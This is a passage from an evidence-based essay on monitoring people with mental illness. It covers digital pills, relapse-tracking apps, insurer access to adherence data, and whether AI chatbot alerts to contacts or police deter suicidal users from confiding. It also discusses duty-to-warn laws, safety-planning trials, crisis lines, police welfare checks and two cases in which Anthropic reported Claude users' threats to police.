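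Freudenreich, who receives research funding from Otsuka, views the 2022 trial more favorably, calling it a good study because it measured hospital stays and not just adherence. But he points out that long-acting injections are already a proven alternative, lowering the risk of relapse by 20% to 30% compared with tablets. When a patient misses an injection, the clinic knows at once, without a sensor or a phone. Cohen and colleagues themselves cite a German study in which half of the patients on tablets had stopped taking them after 50 days, compared with 216 days for those on injections.

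A digital pill might suit people who hate injections or find them coercive. It might also benefit someone who forgets tablets and wants help. But Freudenreich also asks why such a patient shouldn't just use a pillbox that a relative or visiting nurse helps to fill, and nobody has shown that the digital pill works better than that.

### Watching for relapse by phone

Phones can also be used to watch for relapse itself. The Danish MONARCA project built an app for people with bipolar disorder that works much like the plan Nadia made with her nurse. Each day, patients recorded their mood, sleep, activity, whether they had taken their medicine, and early warning signs they had chosen themselves. A nurse followed the entries and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

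In the first randomized trial, published in 2015, Maria Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues gave 78 patients a smartphone. Half used it for monitoring and half as an ordinary phone. After six months, the monitoring had not significantly reduced depression or mania. The monitored patients tended to have more depressive symptoms, though chance could explain the overall difference. In some subgroups, the increase in depressive symptoms was statistically significant, and so was a decrease in manic symptoms.

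A second trial, published in 2020, followed 129 patients for nine months and added data that the phone collected automatically. It again found no significant effect on average symptoms of depression or mania. The monitored group reported a better quality of life and less stress. In further analyses, they had a higher risk of depressive episodes but a lower risk of manic ones.

These signs of harm come from secondary analyses, whose findings are more likely to be false than a trial's main result, but the same pattern appeared in both trials, so it deserves to be taken seriously. Rating a low mood every day may keep a depressed person's attention on it. The nurses may also have been better at catching the start of mania, which patients often enjoy and don't report, than at helping with depression. Neither trial's results can distinguish between these explanations.

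This means an AI assistant that asks about mood every day could do harm. Nadia's plan partly avoids this problem because her assistant looks for signs in what she already writes and asks how she is only when it finds them. The plan also targets mania, for which the MONARCA results are more encouraging. Someone whose main problem is depression might do better with a weekly question, or none.

EMPOWER, a trial in Glasgow and Melbourne, tested a similar idea in people with schizophrenia. Andrew Gumley and colleagues reported the results for 73 people in 2022; 42 used an app that asked about their wellbeing, and 31 received usual care. The software compared each person's answers with their own baseline, and when it found a worrying change, clinical staff decided whether anyone needed to act. Peer support workers helped participants use the app and make sense of what it showed.

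People typically kept using the EMPOWER app for about 31 weeks, while participants in the Abilify MyCite trial typically lasted seven. The figures come from different groups and measure different things, but they suggest that people with schizophrenia will put up with monitoring for months if it is light and a sympathetic person is involved. After a year, the EMPOWER group was less afraid of relapsing than the comparison group. The researchers also linked 13 adverse events in 11 people to the app.

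The trial was designed to test whether a larger trial would be feasible, and it was too small to establish whether the app prevented relapses. Less fear of relapse is a real benefit, because that fear can make every bad night feel like the start of an episode. But this benefit may have come from the peer workers, so a company that copied the app without them couldn't assume that its users would feel safer.

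### A tablet that really does track people

In one version of Ruth's story, she comes to believe that her tablets are tracking her. If her doctor had prescribed Abilify MyCite, she would have been right. Neither he nor her assistant could honestly have told her that it was an ordinary tablet. They could only have explained who received the signal and how to turn it off, which is harder to discuss with someone who already suspects a plot.

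Researchers have little evidence on whether the sensor in a digital pill makes delusions worse. Alipour and colleagues describe a four-week study of 28 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder in which the investigators did not attribute any worsening of psychosis to the sensor. But the study excluded people with more severe symptoms, and only 16 participants had schizophrenia. Finding no such cases among 28 people is also compatible with a true risk as high as one in ten. Cohen and colleagues likewise enrolled people with mild to moderate illness who were willing to wear the patch. Freudenreich mentions patients who would "never swallow a spy", and they are unlikely to volunteer for these trials.

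Having once had a delusion about being watched should not automatically rule someone out of using a digital pill. Someone who is now well and remembers the belief as part of an illness may be able to decide whether to take it. The clinician should ask about past delusions before offering the pill, and agree with the patient on what to do if the sensor starts to frighten them. The obvious choice would be to switch to aripiprazole without a sensor. It is also worth asking about past delusions before setting up an AI assistant to watch for signs of psychosis.

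Consent is more doubtful when a court has ordered the treatment. In many places, a patient can live at home on condition that they follow a treatment plan, and may be taken back to hospital for assessment if they don't. Freudenreich suggests that some of these patients might prefer digital monitoring to an injection. They must have treatment either way, so offering them a choice between a patch and an injection could make the order less intrusive.

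But he might also agree because he thinks saying no will keep him in hospital. He has a real choice if refusing would only get him the tablets or injections the court would have ordered anyway, but not if his doctors hint that refusing the sensor will count against him. Naudet and colleagues add that people from disadvantaged communities face involuntary treatment more often, so any pressure to accept digital monitoring would fall mostly on them. Naudet's group wants good evidence of benefit before anyone recommends such monitoring.

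Courts and clinicians would also have to be careful not to treat every gap in the record as a missed dose. In the earlier example, the man had taken almost two-thirds of the doses missing from the record. Sending him back to hospital because of those gaps would punish him for a loose patch. A missing signal should lead to a conversation with the patient and, if it matters, a blood test.

### Who else can use a record of missed doses

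A record made to help a patient can later be used to decide whether an insurer will pay for the treatment. This has happened with CPAP machines, which treat sleep apnea by blowing air through a mask to keep the sleeper's throat open. Many transmit how long the patient uses them each night. In 2018, Marshall Allen reported in ProPublica that this information reached insurers, sometimes without the patient's knowledge, and that some insurers stopped paying when patients didn't use the machine enough.

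Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, requires patients to use their CPAP machine for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day period to keep their coverage after the first three months. Someone who uses it for three hours and fifty minutes every night has no qualifying nights. The insurer has a fair reason to check, because an unused machine doesn't help anyone. But a patient may be sleeping without it because the mask leaks, and in that case needs a new mask rather than a bill.

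Digital pills came with similar conditions. Mass General Brigham Health Plan (2025) covered Abilify MyCite only for patients who had already tried pillboxes and reminder alarms without success. Their doctor also had to agree to track and document adherence through the manufacturer's software. To renew the coverage, the doctor had to document that the patient's condition had improved, including their stability and adherence. Patients who still had trouble taking their medication could therefore lose coverage.

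Otsuka's privacy notice ruled out selling personal information, but it let the company use, share and commercialize data "for any purpose" once it had removed names and other identifying details. The notice specifically mentioned sharing this data with health plans for research. An insurer couldn't learn from it that a particular patient had missed her tablets, but could still conclude that people with her diagnosis waste expensive drugs. The notice also allowed Otsuka to disclose personal information in response to a subpoena or when someone's physical safety might be at risk.

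An AI assistant's notes could reveal more than a digital pill's data. The pill's sensor recorded only that a dose was missing, unless the patient typed in a reason, while the assistant's notes on Ruth would include that she stopped because of side effects. Her psychiatrist could use that explanation to find her a better drug, but an insurer could also use it as proof that she stopped on purpose.

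A company that tracks a user's medicines could promise not to give the record to insurers or employers, and let the user delete it. It could also store less, such as the current medication list without a history of missed tablets. Insurers would lose little, since they can already see from their own payments whether a patient is collecting a drug.

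## Do people say less, or leave, when they know they are monitored?

Ruth mentioned her missed tablets while asking for a meal plan, and she would have gotten the same plan without mentioning them. If she expected her assistant to tell her psychiatrist or her sister, she might keep quiet next time, and then the assistant couldn't explain the risk of relapse to her.

Opponents of escalation expect suicidal users to do the same. Someone who doesn't want a visit from the police has a reason not to write about a plan to die. The people who set off false alarms, such as a novelist or someone joking about a spreadsheet, have little reason to change what they write. In the earlier example, a classifier caught 1,350 of the 1,500 people in a million who showed real signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flagged 9,985 others. If 40% of the 1,500 stop writing about suicide, it catches only 810. The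 number of false alarms hardly changes, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 12% to under 8%. The company would see fewer suicidal conversations and might think its users were feeling better.

### How much silence would cancel the benefit

Suppose that in a group of users who confide in an assistant, 100 would attempt suicide within a year if the conversations had no effect. The assistant's replies alone would prevent 10 of those attempts, for instance by persuading people to see a doctor. Adding alerts would raise that number to 25 if everyone kept confiding. But if the alerts made 60 of the 100 stop confiding, those 60 would benefit from neither the replies nor the alerts. Together, the replies and alerts would prevent a quarter of the remaining 40 attempts, or 10, the same number as without alerts.

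The benefit disappears when

share who fall silent = 1 − A / B

where A is the number of attempts that conversation alone prevents, and B is the number that conversation and alerts would prevent if nobody fell silent.

| Prevented by conversation alone (A) | Prevented with alerts if nobody falls silent (B) | Silence that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 60% |
| 10 | 15 | 33% |
| 10 | 12 | 17% |
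| 2 | 12 | 83% |

These shares refer to the people who would attempt suicide. If those people are more likely than other users to fall silent, a much smaller overall drop in suicidal conversations could cancel the benefit. The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms.

People who disagree about alerts may really disagree about A, the good that talking to an assistant does. If it does none, nothing is lost when users stop, and even a weak alert may be worth having. Talking to an assistant could also do harm if users confide in it instead of a person, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother fears her daughter did. But someone who has learned to expect the police after confiding in software may also stop telling doctors and friends, which would make the loss larger than in the table.

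### What teenagers would tell a doctor

In the best experiment on confidentiality, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Carol Ford and colleagues played a recording of an imaginary doctor's appointment to 562 students at three Californian high schools. They randomly assigned each student to hear a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise.

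The promises had a larger effect on whether students would come back. 53% would return to the doctor who said nothing about confidentiality, 62% to the one who promised it with exceptions, and 72% to the one who promised it without any. This is fairly good news for a company that has to make exceptions, because explaining them put off fewer students than saying nothing.

The fall from 46.5% to 39% means that about one in six of the students who would have talked would keep quiet. That much silence would cancel almost all the benefit in the third row of the table but only part of it in the first. The comparison is rough because the students only said what they would do, and Ford's team compared a promise with no promise rather than with a warning that the doctor would call someone.

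Teenagers seem especially worried about their parents finding out. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a 1993 survey of 1,295 high school students, 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might learn of it. A teenager who wants to avoid OpenAI's or Meta's alerts to parents can use an unlinked account or another company's chatbot. Explaining the confidentiality rules may reduce the problem. *A Matter of Trust*, a 2024 review, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive subjects with mental health professionals.

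### Believing that someone is listening

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people hold back when they think a person is listening to their conversation with a machine. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk with an animated on-screen interviewer that asked about things like sleep and mood. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and the others that it was a kind of puppet and that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them. In both groups, software ran some of the interviews and a person ran the rest.

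Participants who thought they were alone with a computer reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5, compared with 18.6 for the others) and made less effort to look good. Whether a person or the computer was really in control made no difference to either measure. One participant who knew about the colleague said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The researchers dropped more than a third of the study's participants, many of them because they didn't believe what they had been told about the interviewer. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The researchers also measured how comfortable people felt, not how much they disclosed. In a journal version of the study published the same year, however, observers rated people who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose.

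If the effect depends on what users believe, an alert they haven't heard of can't deter them. NPR's reporting suggests that few users know about Trusted Contact, so it has probably deterred few people so far. Users may also overestimate the risk of being reported. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. With a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is roughly one referral for every five million users, but someone who reads only the headline may think the police are likely to see their messages.

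People open up to software for reasons besides privacy. The trade publication Chief Healthcare Executive describes a study in which soldiers reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on a questionnaire, even when the questionnaire was anonymous. Since nobody could trace the anonymous answers, the interviewer's manner or follow-up questions probably helped. Some users might keep talking to an assistant that responds attentively, even after they learn about alerts.

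### What people hide from therapists

Many people in treatment already conceal suicidal thoughts. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had thought about suicide. The share who had ever hidden this from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* summarizes a survey of 513 young Australians who had been suicidal and had seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about it.

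In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all forced hospitalization, which some expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

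These answers are strong evidence that fear of consequences keeps some people quiet, but the sample was small and included only people who had concealed their thoughts. In the 12-country study, the most common reason for staying quiet was "negative internal experiences" (35.6%), which presumably means feelings such as shame, and a promise never to call anyone would do little for people with that reason.

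*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* is based on interviews with 26 patients in Washington State who attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no such thoughts on a questionnaire. Some had feared an overreaction. One man imagined handcuffs and sirens, and said of his therapist, "I didn't know if she'd call my wife or what she'd do." But many said they weren't suicidal when they filled in the form and had answered truthfully, so confidentiality wouldn't have changed their answers. About a third had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several of those attempts were unplanned. An assistant that someone talks to every day might be available when suicidal thoughts begin, but that would help only if the person were still willing to mention them.

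People seem to tell software things they keep from clinicians. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* cites a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the phone less than 24 hours later. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, found that they most often turned to AI because they expected bad consequences from telling a person, not because they couldn't get care. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of all users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in that finding.

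If people use a chatbot to avoid the consequences of telling someone, adding those consequences should drive some of them away. This prediction is reasonable, but researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they told some chatbot users that a contact or the police might hear about a crisis, then compared what those users and others disclosed.

### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

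Some state laws require therapists to warn people whom a patient threatens. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that these laws, which are meant to prevent killings, raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

An earlier version in Edwards's doctoral thesis, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), sets out the method. States adopted their laws in different years, so Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after the change. In simplified form, the model is

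log(homicide rate) = αM + βD + controls + state effect + year effect

M is 1 when a state requires warnings and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 when it only permits them. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for national changes in crime. The controls include unemployment, police spending, measures of cocaine use and the number of psychologists. In data from 1981 to 2003, α was about 0.05, which corresponds to the 5% increase. Laws that only permitted warnings had no statistically significant effect.

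Edwards checked whether homicides were already rising in the years just before a law passed, and found that they were not. The laws were also generally not associated with changes in car theft, larceny, robbery or manslaughter, as they might have been if the states that adopted them were becoming more violent. The effect was about seven percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers. This fits the theory, because therapists have to warn only identifiable victims.

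The size of the effect is still hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If that held in the United States, five extra killings per 100 would be a 50% increase for that group. Edwards suggests that the laws might also have kept other dangerous people out of treatment, which would make the affected group larger. Even so, the effect would be huge for a rule that applies to a small number of threats.

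The estimate also changed as the work developed. An early draft put the increase at 9%, according to its summary, reproduced in the blog post *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010). Classifying the laws involves judgment too. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014) note in *The Tarasoff Rule* that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty while an earlier review counted 27, partly because Edwards included states whose courts had only signaled that they would impose one. Early research found that many therapists misunderstood their own state's rule, so patients in states without a duty may have heard the same warnings.

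Econometricians have since found another problem with studies of this kind. When states change their laws in different years, the standard model partly compares states that have just adopted a law with states that adopted it earlier. If the law's effect grows or shrinks over time, those comparisons can make the estimate too high or too low. Researchers should repeat the analysis with newer methods before anyone relies on the 5% figure.

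Even if the figure is right, Edwards can't say whether patients hid their violent thoughts, avoided therapy, or found that therapists wouldn't take them. In one survey Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought the rule had made patients at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information, but Edwards warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since the laws increased their liability. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence, which, like a therapist's refusal, could leave a dangerous person with nobody to talk to.

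A companion study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013), found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with duty-to-warn laws and no effect among adults. Ford's experiment makes it plausible that teenagers are more sensitive to confidentiality than adults. But the laws concern threats to other people, and an effect that appears in only one age group may be due to chance.

### Automated watching on Twitter and in schools

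In October 2014 the Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar. Anyone could sign up, and the app then scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "help me" and "hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the person who had signed up. It didn't ask or tell the person who wrote the tweet.

The charity wanted friends to notice messages they might have missed. Many Twitter users with mental health problems were furious. They pointed out that a stalker or an abusive former partner could sign up and learn when someone was at their lowest. Some said they would lock their accounts or stop tweeting about how they felt. The charity suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015, so researchers had little chance to find out how many did so.

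Much of the anger at Radar was about the watcher deciding whom to watch. The people who wrote the tweets didn't find this acceptable even though the tweets were public. Trusted Contact avoids this problem because the user picks who will receive the message.

American students often can't opt out of monitoring. Companies such as Gaggle scan what students write in their school email accounts and documents for signs of suicide, violence and bullying. Gaggle's staff review what the software flags and alert the school, and in an emergency the police may visit the student's home. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, almost six in ten students agreed that they don't share their true thoughts online because someone may be monitoring them.

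Survey answers are weak evidence of what people do, and students who hold back include those who stop themselves from typing something cruel about a classmate. But students can't easily give up a school account, so they are more likely to censor themselves there and write about their worst distress on their own phones. The software's alerts may help the students it still catches, but the number of alerts doesn't measure how many students now write elsewhere.

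### People who want somebody to notice

People hide suicidal thoughts for several reasons, and alerts don't strengthen all of them. In a post on the website Speaking of Suicide (2025), a person who had once been suicidal describes hiding it partly to keep their parents from blaming themselves and partly for fear of being judged. The people the writer eventually told were less harsh than expected. The writer adds that some people keep their plans secret because they don't want anyone to stop them. Those people will avoid any system that might intervene, so a promise of confidentiality would get them to talk only if it ruled out intervention.

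Other patients want more attention than they get. One of the patients interviewed in Washington State had made several suicide attempts and thought that a psychiatric nurse should call immediately when someone with that history starts "sending weird emails". An AI assistant could do something similar. Many people in the bipolar survey and the EMPOWER trial also accepted outside help or monitoring, but they had chosen to take part, so their attitudes are a poor guide to how people would feel about an alert they never agreed to.

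The way therapists give a warning also affects trust. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists reported that warnings they had discussed with the patient beforehand had either a good effect on the relationship or none, while warnings they gave without that discussion damaged it. The therapists were judging their own work, and patients who never came back could not correct them, but the finding supports OpenAI's practice of telling users before it contacts anyone.

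### Saying less, trusting less and leaving

A company could badly misjudge how people respond to monitoring if it goes by how many stop using its product. A user who decides never to mention her health again can go on asking for recipes every day for years. Her use doesn't change, but the assistant learns nothing about whether she is taking her medication.

Trust can also change without a matching change in behavior. A user may dislike that strangers might read their messages but keep confiding because they have nobody else. Another may trust the company more after it handles an alert well, yet say less because the phone call upset their mother. In Ford's experiment, the promises raised willingness to return by 14 percentage points but willingness to disclose by only about half as much.

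Leaving is easier to count than saying less, but it is hard to interpret. Some people who dropped out of the main digital pill trial, for example, may simply have been tired of the patch. A user who leaves an assistant is probably better off if they talk to a friend instead and probably worse off if they move to a chatbot with no safeguards, but the company's records would look the same in both cases.

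### An experiment a company could run

Researchers could begin by repeating Ford's experiment with adults and a chatbot. Each participant would read one of several privacy notices and say what they would be willing to tell the chatbot. OpenAI could also check its past data to see whether users who had been writing about suicide went quiet in the weeks after Sam Altman's remarks about alerting authorities, which ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* covered in September 2025. Many of those users may never have heard the remarks, though, so finding no change wouldn't be very reassuring.

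A randomized test would be better. Companies now explain their alerts mostly in help pages and settings that many users never open. A company could recruit adult volunteers and show half of them, chosen at random, a short, accurate summary of its policy whenever they start talking about their health. The other half could still look up the policy, as they can now. Everyone would have the same protections, and the groups would differ only in how likely they were to know the policy.

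An outside team would need to ask participants every month whether they had thought about suicide, then find out what share of those who said yes had told the assistant. It would also ask whether they trusted the assistant, whether they had started using a different one, and whether they had told a person. Counting suicidal conversations wouldn't be enough, because the company couldn't distinguish people who felt better from people who had stopped telling the assistant about suicidal thoughts.

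If half of the participants with suicidal thoughts normally tell the assistant, the team would need about 1,560 people with such thoughts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. If one participant in 20 has suicidal thoughts during the study, each group would need about 31,000 volunteers, whom a company with a billion users could easily recruit. Detecting a 10% change in suicide deaths would be far harder, requiring about 15 million people in each group if 10 in 100,000 participants die by suicide in a year.

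In running the experiment, the company must not promise secrecy that it won't keep, switch off existing alerts for a comparison group, or send alerts without consent. It should leave teenagers for a later study with stricter safeguards. An independent board should be able to stop the test if people who see the notice start hiding serious danger. Before it knows the results, the company should commit to publishing them.

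If the researchers have to call someone whenever a participant reports suicidal thoughts in the monthly survey, participants may hide those thoughts there too. The team could store the answers under a code that it can't trace to anyone, and list crisis services on the screen straight away. But an ethics committee might reasonably reject a design that prevents researchers from reaching people who report being in danger. The researchers could instead ask each volunteer at the start to name someone they may contact, but people with nobody to name would then be the hardest to recruit.

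## What happens to people after an alarm is raised?

Even if a user knows about the alerts and keeps confiding, and the assistant is right that she is in danger, an alarm makes her safer only if someone then does something that helps. AI companies have published almost nothing about what happened to users after an alarm, so the best evidence comes from people whom hospitals, jails and crisis lines already knew to be suicidal.

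### A safety plan and a few phone calls

A safety plan lists the signs that a crisis is starting, what has helped before and whom to call. Users can already write one alone through Anthropic's helpline banner, but in the version that researchers have tested most, a clinician writes the plan with the person and then phones them over the following weeks.

Barbara Stanley, who developed the method with Gregory Brown, led its best-known study, published in 2018. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study compared 1,186 patients from five emergency departments for American veterans, who got a plan and an average of 3.7 calls, with 454 patients from four departments that gave usual care. Over six months, 3.03% of the first group reported suicidal behavior, compared with 5.29% of the second (Hoffman, 2018, *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement*).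 That is one fewer person reporting suicidal behavior for every 44 who got the plan and calls. But Stanley's team did not assign patients at random and picked the comparison hospitals afterward, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide or intended to in the past month. Everyone got monitoring and emergency referrals after release. Half also wrote a safety plan with a clinician in jail, and the same clinician phoned them afterward, two or three times on average. Among the 655 people released, those with a plan had 42% fewer "suicide events" over the next year, a count that includes attempts, preparations for an attempt, related hospital stays and deaths.

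| Suicide events in the year after release | Monitoring only (313 people) | Monitoring, plan and calls (342 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| One | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Two to nine | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Ten or more | 8.6% | 3.5% |

The plan didn't increase the share of people who got through the year without an event, and it didn't delay the first one. The whole difference comes from the last row. The result held up when the researchers limited the influence of extreme counts, so a handful of unusual people can't explain it. The plan seems mainly to have helped people who would otherwise have gone from one crisis to the next, so it would be too generous to credit it with preventing crises in general. Only three people in the trial are known to have died by suicide, far too few to compare.

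Other brief help has had similar results. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of plans, short therapies, calls and postcards for adults who had attempted suicide. Across 23 trials, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the help. If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have attempted suicide again, about 11 would do so with the help. It is unclear from the trials whether the help got more people into treatment.

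Some of these contacts don't require the person to do anything. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto sent short, friendly letters to patients who had left a psychiatric hospital and then, like many chatbot users, refused further treatment or dropped out of it. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* cites the finding by Motto and Alan Bostrom that fewer of the patients who got letters died by suicide. Later results are less clear. In a 2019 trial, Katherine Anne Comtois and colleagues sent caring texts to some of 658 soldiers and marines. The texts had no significant effect on the trial's main outcomes, but among those who answered the follow-up questions, 9% of those who got texts had attempted suicide, compared with 15% of those who didn't.

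An assistant could help someone write a plan at three in the morning, when no clinician is free, and could send a kind message every month. Nobody knows whether either would work as well without a person involved. The people in these studies also differ from chatbot users because a clinician had usually judged them to be at risk before the help began, and most had agreed to take part. An assistant might also flag people who are not at risk, such as novelists writing about a crisis.

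### What trained supporters did for teenagers

The closest test of a nominated contact is the Youth-Nominated Support Team, a program for teenagers in hospital because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Researchers at the University of Michigan randomly assigned half of 448 teenagers to choose a few caring adults. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the adults learned how to talk with the teenager and help them stick to a treatment plan. Evidence-Based Programs' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II* adds that staff phoned the adults every week for three months.

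In 2019 Cheryl King and colleagues searched national death records for all 448 participants, 11 to 14 years after the trial. Two of those with nominated supporters had died from any cause, compared with 13 of the others.

That result would be remarkable for three months of phone calls to volunteers, but it may not be real. There were so few deaths that three more among the supported teenagers would have left a difference that chance could easily explain. Evidence-Based Programs warns that mortality was one of several outcomes and that the researchers had not named it in advance as a main one, which makes a false positive more likely. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, also cautions against drawing conclusions from so few deaths.

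It is also odd that the program saved lives, because *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm* reports that neither this trial nor an earlier version found a significant reduction in attempts. The supporters might have helped in other ways, such as by keeping the teenagers in treatment or away from drugs, but the death records can't show that. Researchers should repeat the trial.

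Even a successful replication would only weakly support automated alerts. The Michigan supporters knew from the start that the teenager had been in hospital, and they could consult a professional every week. A ChatGPT user's trusted contact may hear nothing for a year, then get an alert at work and have to read OpenAI's advice while frightened. A company could come much closer to the Michigan program by having a trained counselor phone the contact within the hour and again a week later.

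### When the contact can't help, or is part of the danger

A devoted contact may still be unable to help when the alarm is raised. He may be asleep, a flight away, or in a worse state than the user. He may also panic and call the police because he can't think of anything else, which turns a gentle response into one of the harshest. A second contact would help if the first can't. To make panic less likely, the message should begin with something he can do in the next five minutes, such as phoning the user and asking directly whether she is thinking about suicide, and give him a number he can call for advice.

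Abusive contacts are a harder problem. A woman may name her husband as her emergency contact because he is beside her during setup, or because the marriage was good at the time. If he is controlling, he learns from an alert that she is in crisis and has been confiding in an AI assistant. He may take her phone or use the message against her in a custody case. Leaving the transcript out of the alert gives her little protection, because he can demand to see it.

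The company can't reliably detect when a user's chosen contact is a danger to her, but it can avoid adding to that danger. Some days after setup, the assistant could ask her in a private conversation whether she still feels safe with the contact. When it warns her that a message may go out, it should let her redirect the message to another person or a counselor in one step. If she has recently written that she is afraid of the contact, the company should not send him anything. Some users would exploit this rule to block an alert they had agreed to, but that risk seems acceptable because a counselor can still reach them.

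### What crisis lines do, and what callers say

A crisis line counselor can ask the right questions and keep asking, which neither the assistant nor a frightened relative can do. People who fear these lines mostly fear that the counselor will send the police.

The administrators of 988, the American suicide lifeline, have said that fewer than 2% of calls lead to emergency services being sent, and callers agree to many of those dispatches. That figure covers everyone who calls, including people who are lonely or worried about a friend. In 2016 Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls to the lifeline's predecessor in which counselors thought the caller was at imminent risk. Counselors got the caller to help keep themselves safe in about three-quarters of those calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter.

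Both figures can be accurate, and a company should quote the one that fits the user. A user who calls because she is having a bad month is very unlikely to get an unwanted visit. For the kind of user a narrow alert is meant to catch, the chance was closer to one in four, at least before 988 replaced the old number in 2022. An assistant misleads that user if it tells her only that the call is confidential.

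Callers who stay in touch tend to be grateful. In 2018 Gould's team reported on 550 callers who had received follow-up calls from crisis centers, and about 80% of those interviewed said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. People can't know what they would otherwise have done, and there was no comparison group. The interviews also left out anyone who refused further contact, as people might well do after police came to their door against their will. Trans Lifeline's survey reached more of those people but doesn't show how common they are. Researchers do not seem to have followed a representative group of callers after a dispatch they had refused, although how those callers fared is the first thing a company would want to know before arranging a dispatch.

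### Police at the door

In a welfare check, officers go to someone's home to find out whether they are all right. Most checks end without injury, but The Washington Post counted 178 people whom American police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after someone called for help on their behalf. Ayobami Laniyonu and Phillip Atiba Goff estimated in 2021, from the records of nine police departments, that people with serious mental illness were more than ten times as likely as others to be injured by police. Some of that gap exists because police meet them more often. The estimate doesn't measure the risk of a single visit, and nobody publishes a good national figure for that.

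Even a small risk of injury from each police visit adds up when many alarms are false. In the earlier example, a basic classifier raised 11,335 alarms in a week among a million users. If a company sent the police after every alarm, and one visit in 200 injured somebody (an invented rate), the visits would injure about 57 people that week, about 50 of whom would have shown no real sign of planning suicide.

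Some cities can send health workers instead of police. Denver's STAR program sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to suitable emergency calls. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne found in 2022 that reports of minor crimes fell by 34% in the areas it served, and that violent crime didn't rise. This is decent evidence that a city can safely leave officers out of many calls. But the study didn't measure suicide, and the program avoids calls where somebody has a weapon. A company that decides to send help should ask for a mobile crisis team where there is one, though a caller in another state often can't choose who responds.

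### Two Claude users whom Anthropic reported

AI companies have begun reporting users to the police, but the known cases concern threats to other people. In August 2026, Anthropic told San Francisco police about a man who had written to Claude that he had a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later told a reporter he had been joking. The police did not charge or detain him, according to an Al Jazeera article in the Dominican Republic Post.

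The American Prospect reports that Anthropic, citing an internal policy, refused to show the police what he had written. This protected the rest of his conversations, but officers had only the company's word that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", as Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* puts it. They could not judge the tone themselves. Giving them only the few relevant messages would have been better for everyone, including him.

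*You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest report in the Florida case. According to the report, a woman told Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring passed the messages to human reviewers, who informed the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She said she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*), and the court set her arraignment for November 2.

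It was reasonable to report her case, since a threat against a named building followed by news of a gun is about as specific as such messages get. It is unknown whether the report prevented anything. The published accounts don't mention anyone offering her mental health care. So far, she has been jailed and given a public defender.

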